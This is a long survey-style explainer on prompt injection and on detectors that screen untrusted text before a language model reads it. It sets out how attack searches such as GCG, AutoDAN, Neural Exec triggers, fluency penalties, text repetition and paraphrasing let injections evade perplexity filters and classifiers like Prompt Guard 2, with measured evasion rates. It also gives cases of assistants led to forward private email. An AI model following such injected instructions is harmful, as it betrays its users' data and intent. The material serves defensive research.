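# Fluent Prompt Injections and the Evasion of Perplexity Filters and Injection Detectors

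## Prompt injection, detectors and the two ways of generating attack text

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in untrusted text, such as a web page, email, shared document or tool output, to redirect the language model that reads it. The model receives its user's request and this outside text as one sequence, and current models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

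*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker plants an instruction where the model will later retrieve it, instead of prompting the model directly. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Jailbreaks, which aim to get around a model's safety training, are direct injections.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a gardening club, gives the date of the next meeting and also asks any assistant that handles it to end its summary with a compliment to tulips. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked. The compliment harms nobody, but a stranger has decided part of what the assistant wrote. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, count even harmless cases like this as security failures. They compare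 them to violations of a computer security rule that a region of memory may hold data or runnable code, but never both.

An attacker can use the same route to do more harm once the assistant has tools. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who regularly asks Google's Gemini model to summarize unread mail, and an attacker whose message causes the assistant to forward the user's private emails. The attacker does not know beforehand what those emails contain, so the injected text has to work with whatever the assistant retrieves.

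### Where the detector sits

A common defense places a detector between the untrusted text and the target model, which is the model the attacker wants to redirect. In the usual arrangement, described in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), the detector gives each text a score *p*, its estimate of the probability that the text is an attack. The application blocks the text if *p* is at or above a threshold *t* and otherwise passes it to the target model. The detector would therefore score the gardening club's message before the assistant's model processed it. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a block is final because the input never reaches the model. Some systems instead put a detector after the target model to check its output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat this as the same type of defense in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

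Researchers have put four kinds of detector in this position or close to it. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is under a language model and blocks the text if it exceeds a limit. A trained detector is a classifier trained on examples of attacks and benign text. A language model can also serve as a judge, with the operator prompting it to state whether the input contains an injection. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the target model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text.

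The four differ considerably in practice. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions of the perplexity filter. One scores the whole text, and the other scores it in consecutive chunks and raises an alarm if any chunk looks improbable. Trained detectors are small and take little compute to run. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which recurs throughout the research on this subject, labels a string benign or malicious and comes in sizes of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel.

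A judge follows instructions, so text addressed to it can mislead it, a weakness that a plain classifier lacks. Biswas appended a short note to roughly 210 malicious inputs, assuring the judge that the content was safe. The judge then missed 31 attacks that it had caught without the note, but caught 10 that it had missed. Prompt Guard 2 still caught every attack it had caught before and flagged 108 more of the same inputs, apparently because the note added wording typical of attacks.

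The probe is not quite a gate, since the target model has to process the text before there are any activations to examine. TaskTracker, the probe that Abdelnabi and colleagues built in 2024, records the model's activations after the user's request alone and again after the request together with the outside text. A linear classifier then works on the difference. On six language models, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen text with an injection scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time. The test included kinds of attack that were not in the probe's training data. According to *DriftNet* (2026), a paper that proposes a different sort of detector, all such probes need access to the target model's internals while it runs, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use them. The same paper cites a study in which near-perfect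 probe scores could reflect incidental correlations in the test data.

A detector can be good at detecting that an injection is present but poor at detecting whether it has taken effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separated injections that the target model carried out from those it ignored. Two detectors, PIShield and J-Lens, were better at picking out the failed attacks than the successful ones on both models in the study. The proposed explanation is that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace inside the model and is also easy for the model to reject. A different probe measured how strongly the model's internal state represented the injected passage as coming from the user. Across 1,000 sampled trials, attack success rose from 2% where this measure was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

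### Gradient search and rewriting

Attack programs produce injections in two main ways. One is gradient search, which starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces some of them, using the target model's gradients to choose replacements that should make the attacker's desired output more probable. This objective doesn't favor readable text, so the result, called a gradient trigger, is usually gibberish, which perplexity filters catch.

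The other way is to have a language model rewrite an injection already written in ordinary language. The program tests each new wording on the target model, the detector or both, and uses the results to choose the next one. A rewritten injection can read like any other sentence in a business email, so a perplexity filter has little basis for flagging it.

A gradient search can also produce more fluent text if the attacker adds a penalty for improbable text. Still, Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the wording. One difficulty with gradient methods is that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behavior.

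### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can search depends on their access to the target systems. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With full access, known as white-box, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. At the middle level, the attacker can send any input and receives scores, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker receives only the final reply or label. Shi and colleagues call the middle level gray-box and consider it realistic even for a closed model, since an attacker can often approximate the hidden probabilities indirectly.

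These levels apply separately to the detector and to the target model. An attacker may have a detector's full weights but see only the replies of the assistant behind it. This combination is probably common, because several detectors are public. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, run it locally, and revise an injection against its scores as often as they like before sending anything to the real system. Hiding the score in the deployed product does not prevent this. An injection that evades the local copy is most likely to evade the deployed detector when the operator runs the same version unchanged. Meta recommends that developers train the detector further on data from their own application. This makes it differ from the public version, but how much protection that adds has to be measured.

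*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) was a public contest in which people sent injections to a simulated email assistant. Its rules show what information and tools a moderately informed attacker might have. The organizers explained how each defense worked and pointed participants to public descriptions or downloadable detectors where these existed. They also told participants which stages of the attack each submission had passed. They withheld the assistant's written output, its system prompt and the exact name of the tool that the injection had to trigger.

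### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

An attacker with any of this feedback can adapt the text to the defense. Many tests exclude this possibility by using a fixed attack set, a list of attacks made before the test and not changed in response to the detector. Shire and Kim deliberately built PIDS-Bench this way. Their attacker receives no feedback, and they published checksums of the data so that others can verify they are testing on the same inputs. A fixed set allows a fair comparison between detectors and can include many benign inputs, which tests built around attacks often neglect.

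An adaptive attack, by contrast, is one that the attacker revises against the particular defense it faces, and its results can differ greatly from those of a fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps to its task. The fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, succeeded against defenses of this sort as little as 1% of the time. When a search program revised its injections against the defense, more than 95% succeeded. Prompt sandwiching is not a detector, but the lesson applies to detectors too. Shi and colleagues likewise report that small adaptations defeated many defenses that had done well on their own fixed set of attacks.

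The results of adaptive attacks depend on how hard and how cleverly somebody searched, and a failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each defense takes to break. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defense, and tested on different tasks, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. A high adaptive success rate shows what a determined attacker can do, but it does not estimate the share of everyday attacks that will get through.

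### Error rates and joint success

A detector makes two kinds of error. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that it passes as benign, or the attacker's evasion rate. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags as attacks. Lowering the threshold *t* catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign prompts in one reference collection, while Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the false-positive rate in their contest below 5%. The two studies' false-negative rates are therefore not directly comparable, and their attacks also differ.

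Even a false-positive rate of 1% can matter a lot when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 emails contain injections, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 40% will stop 6 injections and about 100 ordinary emails, so about 94% of its alarms will be false.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the target model carries out the injected task. An attacker who first succeeds on the hundredth try in a single scenario has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Studies also define success differently. Shi and colleagues require the model's output to contain the attacker's intended function call, in the correct format and with the private data in it. Shire and Kim use "attack success" to mean only that an injection evades the detector, and they state that it may still have no effect on the model behind it.

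Joint success is the most important figure for a system with a detector in front. It is the share of injections that pass the detector and that the target model also carries out. The invented counts below show how much it can differ from the evasion rate. In each row, a tester sends 100 injections to the detector and, separately, to the target model without a detector.

| Wording of the 100 injections | Pass the detector | Target model carries out the task | Both |
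|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| Revised only to evade the detector | 95 | 12 | 10 |

The revision lowers joint success from 15% to 10%, even though it raises the false-negative rate from 40% to 95%, because the milder wording works less often on the target model. Someone who looked only at the detector would wrongly conclude that the attacker had gained a great deal. Joint success, in the last column, has to be counted injection by injection. Multiplying the two separate rates in the first row would give 20%, which is too high because the blunt injections that work best on the model in this example are also the ones the detector tends to catch.

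Biswas measured a real case of this kind. A language model paraphrased 91 injections, and the program kept whichever version Prompt Guard 2 scored lowest, without regard to the target model. The detector's false-negative rate rose from 0.593 to 0.989, while the injections' success rate against a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fell from 0.385 to 0.154. Every paraphrase that succeeded also evaded the detector, so the rate of joint success was also 0.154. That figure is uncertain because there were so few injections (the 95% interval runs from 0.088 to 0.231), and Biswas regards it as a lower bound because the program had only four paraphrases of each injection to choose from.

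In the first phase of the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, some 180,000 submissions reached the assistant undetected, and about 7,200 of them (4%) triggered the email tool. Of the roughly 183,000 submissions that a detector flagged, 34,000 (19%) would have triggered it. The organizers take the gap as a sign of a trade-off between evading detection and steering the model. Part of the gap may also arise because the undetected group presumably includes many weak attempts that no detector would flag and that would not affect any model.

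## Perplexity measurements of gradient triggers and fluent text

A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks, only a language model to score the text and a threshold. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the usual definition:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all *n* tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. Perplexity is therefore the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

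The table shows this calculation for a four-word message from the gardening club and for the same words out of order. Each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Text | Probability of each token | Product | Fourth root | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club meets Tuesday | 0.2, 0.05, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Tuesday the meets club | 0.0005, 0.01, 0.0002, 0.001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

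### Whole-text and windowed filters

A filter that scores a whole text at once can miss a short strange passage, because averaging reduces the passage's effect on the score. Suppose the scrambled message sits in a 40-token email whose other 36 tokens have a perplexity of 10. The whole email scores only about 16. A filter that scores 10 tokens at a time would give 63 to a window containing all four scrambled words, and a four-token window that lined up with them exactly would score 1,000. But a rare name or a typing error also affects the score more in a short window.

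The operator also has to choose a scoring model. *LatentBreak* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, implemented three detectors. One averaged over the whole prompt using the target model's probabilities. The other two slid a window along the prompt, one using the target model and the other a separate model. *LatentBreak* notes that some models are worse than others at detecting a local rise in perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that scores from different models are not comparable. This affects the measurements below, where the scoring models include GPT-2 (an open model from 2019), Vicuna and Qwen.

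The formula gives no threshold, so researchers choose one from data. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* used the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. The filter would then pass all of those requests unmodified and react only to text an attacker had added. Alon and Kamfonas chose 997, the threshold with the best F2 score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, collected more than 20,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and set the threshold at 884, accepting false alarms on 10% of them. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies manipulated chatbot answers rather than injections, used a sliding window of 10 tokens and allowed false alarms on at most 5% of texts.

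A threshold set on benign text fixes the false-positive rate in advance, at least for similar text. If the threshold is set on attack prompts, someone still has to measure how often the filter wrongly flags ordinary users' prompts.

### How GCG search produces gibberish

The early perplexity filters had one main opponent, greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to make jailbreak suffixes, which are strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The attacker picks a target output, usually the first words of a compliant answer, and the program looks for a string *S* that minimizes

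L(S) = −log P(target output | prompt containing S)

The program begins with a placeholder, such as a row of 20 exclamation marks, and improves it over several hundred rounds. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss at every position, which roughly estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there. It draws random replacements from the most promising tokens, runs the model on the candidate strings, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. This check is necessary because the gradient estimate is often wrong about the effect of swapping a whole token.

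A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and usually only a small fraction of them would make sense at a given point in a sentence. Since L(S) measures only the effect on the target output, the program will almost always choose some tokens that don't make sense.

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, adapted the method to prompt injection. They divided an injection into a payload, the instruction in ordinary language, and an execution trigger, the surrounding text that makes the model treat the payload as an instruction. Handwritten triggers are typically instructions to ignore what came before. Pasquini and colleagues left the payload unchanged and searched for a trigger with 15 tokens before it and 5 after it. The target output was the model's response to the payload alone. They averaged the loss over many prompts and payloads so that a single trigger would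 work with nearly any of them.

Across four open models, these triggers succeeded in 91% of test cases on average. On each model they were at least twice as effective as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. The search excluded line breaks and unprintable characters. An extra term kept the surrounding passage close to its original meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model, so that a retrieval system would still select it. None of these conditions favors readable wording, and the triggers were mixtures of brackets, code-comment marks and unrelated words. When the search started from a handwritten trigger, the result kept some recognizable phrasing but usually worked slightly less well.

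The main text of *Neural Exec* reports no perplexity scores. Its triggers look like text that a perplexity filter catches, but the attacker embeds each one in ordinary prose. This prose would lower a whole-text score, as the 36 ordinary tokens do in the email above, so a windowed filter would probably do better.

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents another universal gradient attack. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such work with attacks on agents. Making an agent take a harmful action with one of its tools is harder than making a model produce a chosen piece of output.

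### The filter studies of 2023

The first measurements of perplexity filters against GCG come from jailbreak research, so the scored text is a user's prompt rather than an email or a web page. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and obtained 1,407 prompts for 67 harmful requests. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. All scored above 200 except the prompts that still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search had started. Those scored below 18, and Alon and Kamfonas treated them as harmless rather than as real attacks.

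Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found some with perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, so a perplexity threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag these prompts. They were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words in other languages. GCG prompts are long because they consist of a full request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together, which raised the F2 score to 94.2%, from 87.2% with a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000.

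In the test set, that classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG prompts. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks because their perplexity resembled that of normal text, a weakness that was already evident in 2023 and is the filter's main one.

*Baseline Defenses* tested GCG suffixes on five open chat models. The whole-text filter let through at most 1% of the suffixes on any model, and the windowed filter let through none. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged about 6% and the windowed filter about 9%, averaged over the five models. The whole-text filter's false alarm rate ranged from about 3% when Falcon computed the probabilities to 11% when Vicuna did, and the windowed filter's ranged from 2% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco.

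### Gradient searches with a fluency term

*Baseline Defenses* also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a penalty for improbable text to the search, as part of a weighted sum:

L(S) = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GCG, and a larger α puts more weight on fluent text. At α = 0.1, almost every suffix passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and harmful requests succeeded about as often without a suffix as with one. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed a filter with a 10-token window from 17% to 32%.

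The paper attributed the result to the weakness of existing text optimizers and left open whether someone would build a stronger one. Zhu and colleagues published one the same year. They argued that GCG's fixed-length string was part of the problem, since a change to an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. Their program, AutoDAN, writes its suffix from left to right, one token at a time, much as a language model does. (An unrelated program with the same name uses a genetic algorithm.)

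For each new position, AutoDAN scores every token in the vocabulary by adding the gradient's estimate of how much the token helps the attack to the token's log-probability given the text so far. It shortlists the highest-scoring tokens, runs the model on them to replace the gradient estimate with the actual value, and samples from the best. The attack term determines the choice where many words would fit, because their log-probabilities are close together. It barely matters in the middle of a word that can end in only one way, because the right ending has a much higher log-probability than the alternatives.

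The table shows Zhu and colleagues' measurements on Vicuna-7B for harmful requests that the search had not trained on. The filter ran on Vicuna-13B with a threshold of 884.

| Search program | Success without filter | Success with filter | Perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |

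AutoDAN's suffixes were far more predictable than real user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. A filter threshold low enough to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60% would have flagged more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

AutoDAN's lead was smaller on two other open models, Guanaco and Pythia. Behind the filter, AutoDAN succeeded 89% of the time on Guanaco and 96% on Pythia, compared with 70% and 79% for GCG with a perplexity term. Zhu and colleagues think the lead was smaller because these models are easier to jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful whenever the reply did not open with a standard refusal, which they found overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

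*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) builds jailbreak suffixes without gradients, using tokens to which the target model already assigns high probability. It ranks these tokens by how much they narrow the gap between the model's score for starting a refusal and its score for starting a compliant answer. In the version accepted for NeurIPS 2026, five of these suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, averaged over three Qwen models, while three GCG suffixes had a median of 29,885. Both samples are small, and other suffixes from the same method had higher perplexities, with 720 and 3,086 as representative values.

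Li and Liu also ran the attacks through a filter with a threshold of 1,000, which scored the request and suffix together. They tried eight suffixes per request for each method and counted a success if any of them worked. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but reduced that of their own suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. Random characters followed by a short affirmative phrase succeeded 54.4% of the time without the filter and 52.7% with it, so a filter tuned to GCG's extreme scores can let nonsense through as well. Li and Liu suggest that scoring the suffix separately might help, but they did not test this. The defender would also need to know where the suffix begins.

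### Perplexity filters against injections

Everything discussed since *Neural Exec* concerns jailbreaks. Injections differ in ways that could help or hurt the filter. The hostile text usually sits inside a longer document, and documents contain tables, addresses and code that a chat prompt often lacks. An injected instruction also doesn't have to overcome a model's training against harmful requests, so an attacker may need to distort the text less to make it work.

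Zhan and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on two simulated agents that received injections in tool outputs. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Half of the injections were meant to cause a directly harmful action, such as a payment, and half were meant to obtain private data. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama3-8B, and the researchers computed perplexity with each agent's own model.

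The filter caught none of the original handwritten injections because the researchers had set its threshold at the highest perplexity among those same injected tool responses. The result therefore does not show how well a filter could detect handwritten injections. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, but the study did not measure false positives on clean tool output.

The perplexity filter caught 65% of injections with added GCG strings but 1% of those with AutoDAN strings. With the filter in place, AutoDAN injections succeeded in 76% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 61% on the Llama agent, compared with 24% and 22% for GCG strings produced by a search that did not include the filter. These rates count a flagged injection as a failure. The attacker had full access to both the agent and the filter, so the figures describe a strong opponent. The same kind of combined search can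 use a trained detector's score instead of perplexity.

Shi and colleagues found a similar split in their tests on Gemini. A perplexity filter worked very well against the gibberish that one of their search programs produced, but poorly against readable injections. They also warn of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are common in the documents an assistant reads.

An attacker can also lower perplexity by repeating the text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of injections that reach a model through document search, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 malicious documents and 100 clean ones. The malicious documents had higher perplexity at first. After the attacker repeated the malicious text within the document, its perplexity fell to 14.4, below the average for clean text, and further repeats lowered it more. According to the study, duplication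 changes neither the text's instructions nor how well it is retrieved.

Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model soon gives high probability to the continuation of a repeated pattern, and the formula averages log-probabilities over all tokens. Suppose the scrambled message from the beginning of this section appears ten times in a row, and the model gives each token in the nine later copies a probability of 0.5. The perplexity of the whole string drops from 1,000 to about 3.7, well below that of the readable sentence. A four-token window over the first copy would still score 1,000, so repetition mainly evades whole-text filters. The leftover rows of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data had low scores for the same reason.

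The natural variation in perplexity across a large document collection can also help attackers avoid detection. *Someone Hid It* (2026) studied attacks on the retrieval step, which aim to manipulate search results rather than give the model an instruction. The attacks raised the perplexity of every altered document. But in collections of around 50,000 documents, most altered documents still scored below the 100 highest originals, and none scored above the highest. An operator who discarded the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would probably have missed most of the altered ones.

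### Low perplexity and readability

Perplexity is an unreliable measure of whether a person can read a text, because it can be high for readable text and low for unreadable text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and that doubling the final letter, an ordinary typing error, raises it to 1,045. The sentence is still easy to read, but its perplexity is now above 997, the threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found best with the same scoring model.

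Thompson and Sklar (2024) report the reverse case in *FLRT*, which is also about jailbreaks. They added a fluency term to a search descended from GCG, and some of the resulting strings had low perplexity without being readable. One attack had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B but was nonsense to a human reader. Some strings repeated a single token dozens of times, and others were odd sequences that happened to score well on the particular model the search used to measure fluency.

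Thompson and Sklar averaged perplexity over several models, since a string that exploits a quirk of one is unlikely to exploit the same quirk in all of them. They also added a token-repetition penalty that grew faster than the number of repeats. The resulting prompts rambled but looked much more like human writing. They succeeded against Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B more than 93% of the time, with perplexities below 33.

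A defender can borrow both ideas, scoring text with several models and counting repeated passages, to catch some of the nonsense that a single perplexity score misses. Neither method would catch an attack that reads well. Thompson and Sklar regard judgments by people or by a language model as the best measure of readability, but considered them too resource-intensive to run inside a search. *Adversarial Decoding*, another attack paper from 2024, did test a readability judge.

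Readable text can still look suspicious to a person. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, 16 annotators who knew the possible attacks looked for manipulated answers. They spotted at least 95% of those in which the attacker had inserted a stock formula, such as an appeal to authority. When the attack had shaped the whole answer, they marked only 14% as manipulated, close to the 12% of untouched answers they wrongly marked. A trained detector can learn to recognize phrasing typical of attacks, but perplexity does not measure it directly.

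### What a perplexity filter still catches, and at what cost

A perplexity filter still stops raw GCG output, and a windowed filter with a short enough window stops it even inside a longer text. This has some value because GCG programs are public, and the filter forces their users to switch to a search that also controls fluency or to a different kind of attack. The filter also needs no retraining when a new gibberish attack appears. It doesn't help against handwritten injections or fluent machine-made ones, which are easier for an attacker to produce than GCG strings.

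A perplexity filter also regularly flags legitimate text. If the 6% rate that *Baseline Defenses* found for ordinary instructions also held for email, the filter would stop about 600 of every 10,000 legitimate messages. The actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how much code, foreign-language text and shorthand the messages contain. *Baseline Defenses* calls the loss of one benign request in ten untenable and suggests passing high-perplexity prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them. Zhu and colleagues also mention manual review.

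There may be more information in how a model's uncertainty changes through a text than in a single average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that fluent jailbreak suffixes can match the whole-prompt perplexity of normal text while still causing spikes in a windowed score. A single spike proves little, since a typing error causes one too. Their detector therefore looks for a rise that lasts. At each token it takes the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and compares it with the level in the application's fixed system prompt. It then keeps a running total, which in the standard form of this test is

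Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

where *zᵢ* is the standardized entropy at token *i* and *k* is a small allowance. An isolated spike raises the total briefly, and the following ordinary tokens bring it back to zero. If the entropy stays high, the total keeps growing until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm. The method was designed for suffixes on user prompts. A retrieved web page can move from prose to menus to code within a few lines, and such a change may raise entropy for long stretches without any attack.

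## Tests of trained detectors on fixed attack sets

A trained detector learns from labelled examples, so it can in principle catch readable injections that a perplexity filter lets through. How well this works depends on how closely new attacks resemble the examples and on which texts the developers labelled as attacks.

### Construction of the detectors

Prompt Guard 2 and the detector from the security company Protect AI both start from DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft language models. A DeBERTa model is an encoder: it reads a whole text at once and converts it into numbers. The developers add a final layer that turns these numbers into two raw scores, *a* for attack and *b* for benign, and then train the model on labelled texts. The detector's output is

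p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

By default, the software chooses the label with the higher raw score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

Meta trained Llama Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of web text, user prompts, injections and jailbreaks, along with its own synthetic injections and attacks on earlier versions, according to the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. The 86M version uses a multilingual encoder, while the 22M version uses a smaller one without multilingual pretraining and runs almost five times as fast. Meta also changed how the detector splits text into tokens to make it harder for attackers to disguise words with extra spaces. Training penalizes extreme raw scores on benign examples, which is meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

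Meta's "malicious" label covers only explicit attempts to override instructions the model has already received, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it after finding it too broad to be useful. The gardening club's request for a compliment to tulips is not an attempt to override any instructions, so on a strict reading of the label, Prompt Guard 2 is right to pass it.

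Meta reports that the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks on a private test of English jailbreak detection, at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.7% for the 22M version and 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta also tested detectors on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, allowing each to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. The 86M version prevented 81.2% of attacks, the 22M version 78.4%, and Protect AI's detector 22.2%. Nobody outside Meta can repeat the first test, and in the second Meta compared its own detector with a competitor's.

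Protect AI's detector, called ProtectAI in the research papers, is an English-only model that labels prompts "safe" or "injection". *NEW to LLM Guard*, the announcement of the current version, describes a collection of more than 300,000 prompts, from which the company removed most jailbreaks because it wanted a separate detector for them. When a user, timesler, asked for more information in *Details of training dataset(s)*, the developers replied that they mix public data with custom injections and keep some details confidential. Outside testers therefore cannot be sure that a public test set was absent from the detector's training data.

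Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports 99.74% recall, 91.59% precision and 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from collections not used in training. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged roughly 9% of the benign ones. The card also warns against scanning system prompts because the detector raises false alarms on them.

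PIGuard came out of research on such false alarms. Li, Liu and Xiao first published it in 2024 as InjecGuard, together with a test set called NotInject. According to Shire and Kim, Li and colleagues concluded that detectors had learned to treat certain words as evidence of an attack, and proposed a token-level change to training. Neither of the two independent studies discussed below tested PIGuard.

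ProtectAI has the same 512-token limit as Prompt Guard 2. Splitting a long document, as Meta advises, gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each segment of a clean document had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a document of ten segments would have an almost 10% chance of raising at least one.

### Thresholds carried over to other attacks

An operator usually has to choose a threshold before knowing what kinds of attack will come. Biswas reproduced this situation with ProtectAI and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. He set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts in a public collection from the company deepset, and left it unchanged. With so few prompts, each threshold depends on about four that scored highest.

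The deepset collection also supplied 263 direct injections, and another public collection supplied 396 jailbreaks. For indirect injections, Biswas used emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark and added an instruction to the end of each. Sixty of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation. The other 150 were behavior overrides, which changed the form of the model's output, for example by translating it, encoding it or replacing words with emoji. The table gives the false-negative rates.

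| Detector | Threshold | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful text in a document | Behavior override in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.028 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, although ProtectAI's result may be too favorable because Protect AI lists the same jailbreak collection among its training data. They missed more than half of the direct injections. Meta measured its 97.5% detection rate at the same nominal false-positive rate, so the difference comes mainly from the two tests using different texts.

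All three detectors had their highest false-negative rate on behavior overrides, and each caught less than a third of them. The 95% intervals for that rate run from 0.62 to 0.77 for the two larger detectors and from 0.93 to 0.99 for the smallest. The harmful group is smaller, and the larger Prompt Guard 2's false-negative rate on it is 0.22, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.33.

Prompt Guard 2 would have missed even more at its default threshold. The 86M version's average score on the 150 behavior overrides was about 0.003, so at most one of them could have scored 0.5 or higher. Its average on the 60 harmful injections was 0.093, so at the default threshold it would have missed at least four out of five, including most of those it caught at Biswas's much lower threshold.

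The low thresholds led ProtectAI to flag 40% of the 778 clean emails and tables, the larger Prompt Guard 2 to flag 15%, and the smaller one 3%. Biswas then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of these clean documents. The share of behavior overrides that the detectors missed rose to 99% for ProtectAI, 96% for the larger Prompt Guard 2, and 100% for the smaller one.

No threshold on ProtectAI's scores would have separated clean documents from those with a behavior override. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.42, so a clean document was somewhat more likely to score higher than one with an override. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 had areas of 0.63 and 0.59, only a little better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.91. It still missed 81% of the overrides at the threshold carried over from direct prompts, but it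 flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents, so a lower threshold should improve its results considerably.

### Confident misses

Biswas also measured how confidently the detectors passed the attacks they missed. His severity measure is the average of 1 − *p* over missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's score. On behavior overrides, it was 0.993 for ProtectAI, 0.998 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.996 for the smaller. The threshold guarantees part of this result, because an attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 must score below 0.004 and therefore have a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average missed attack scored below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty, depending on the test.

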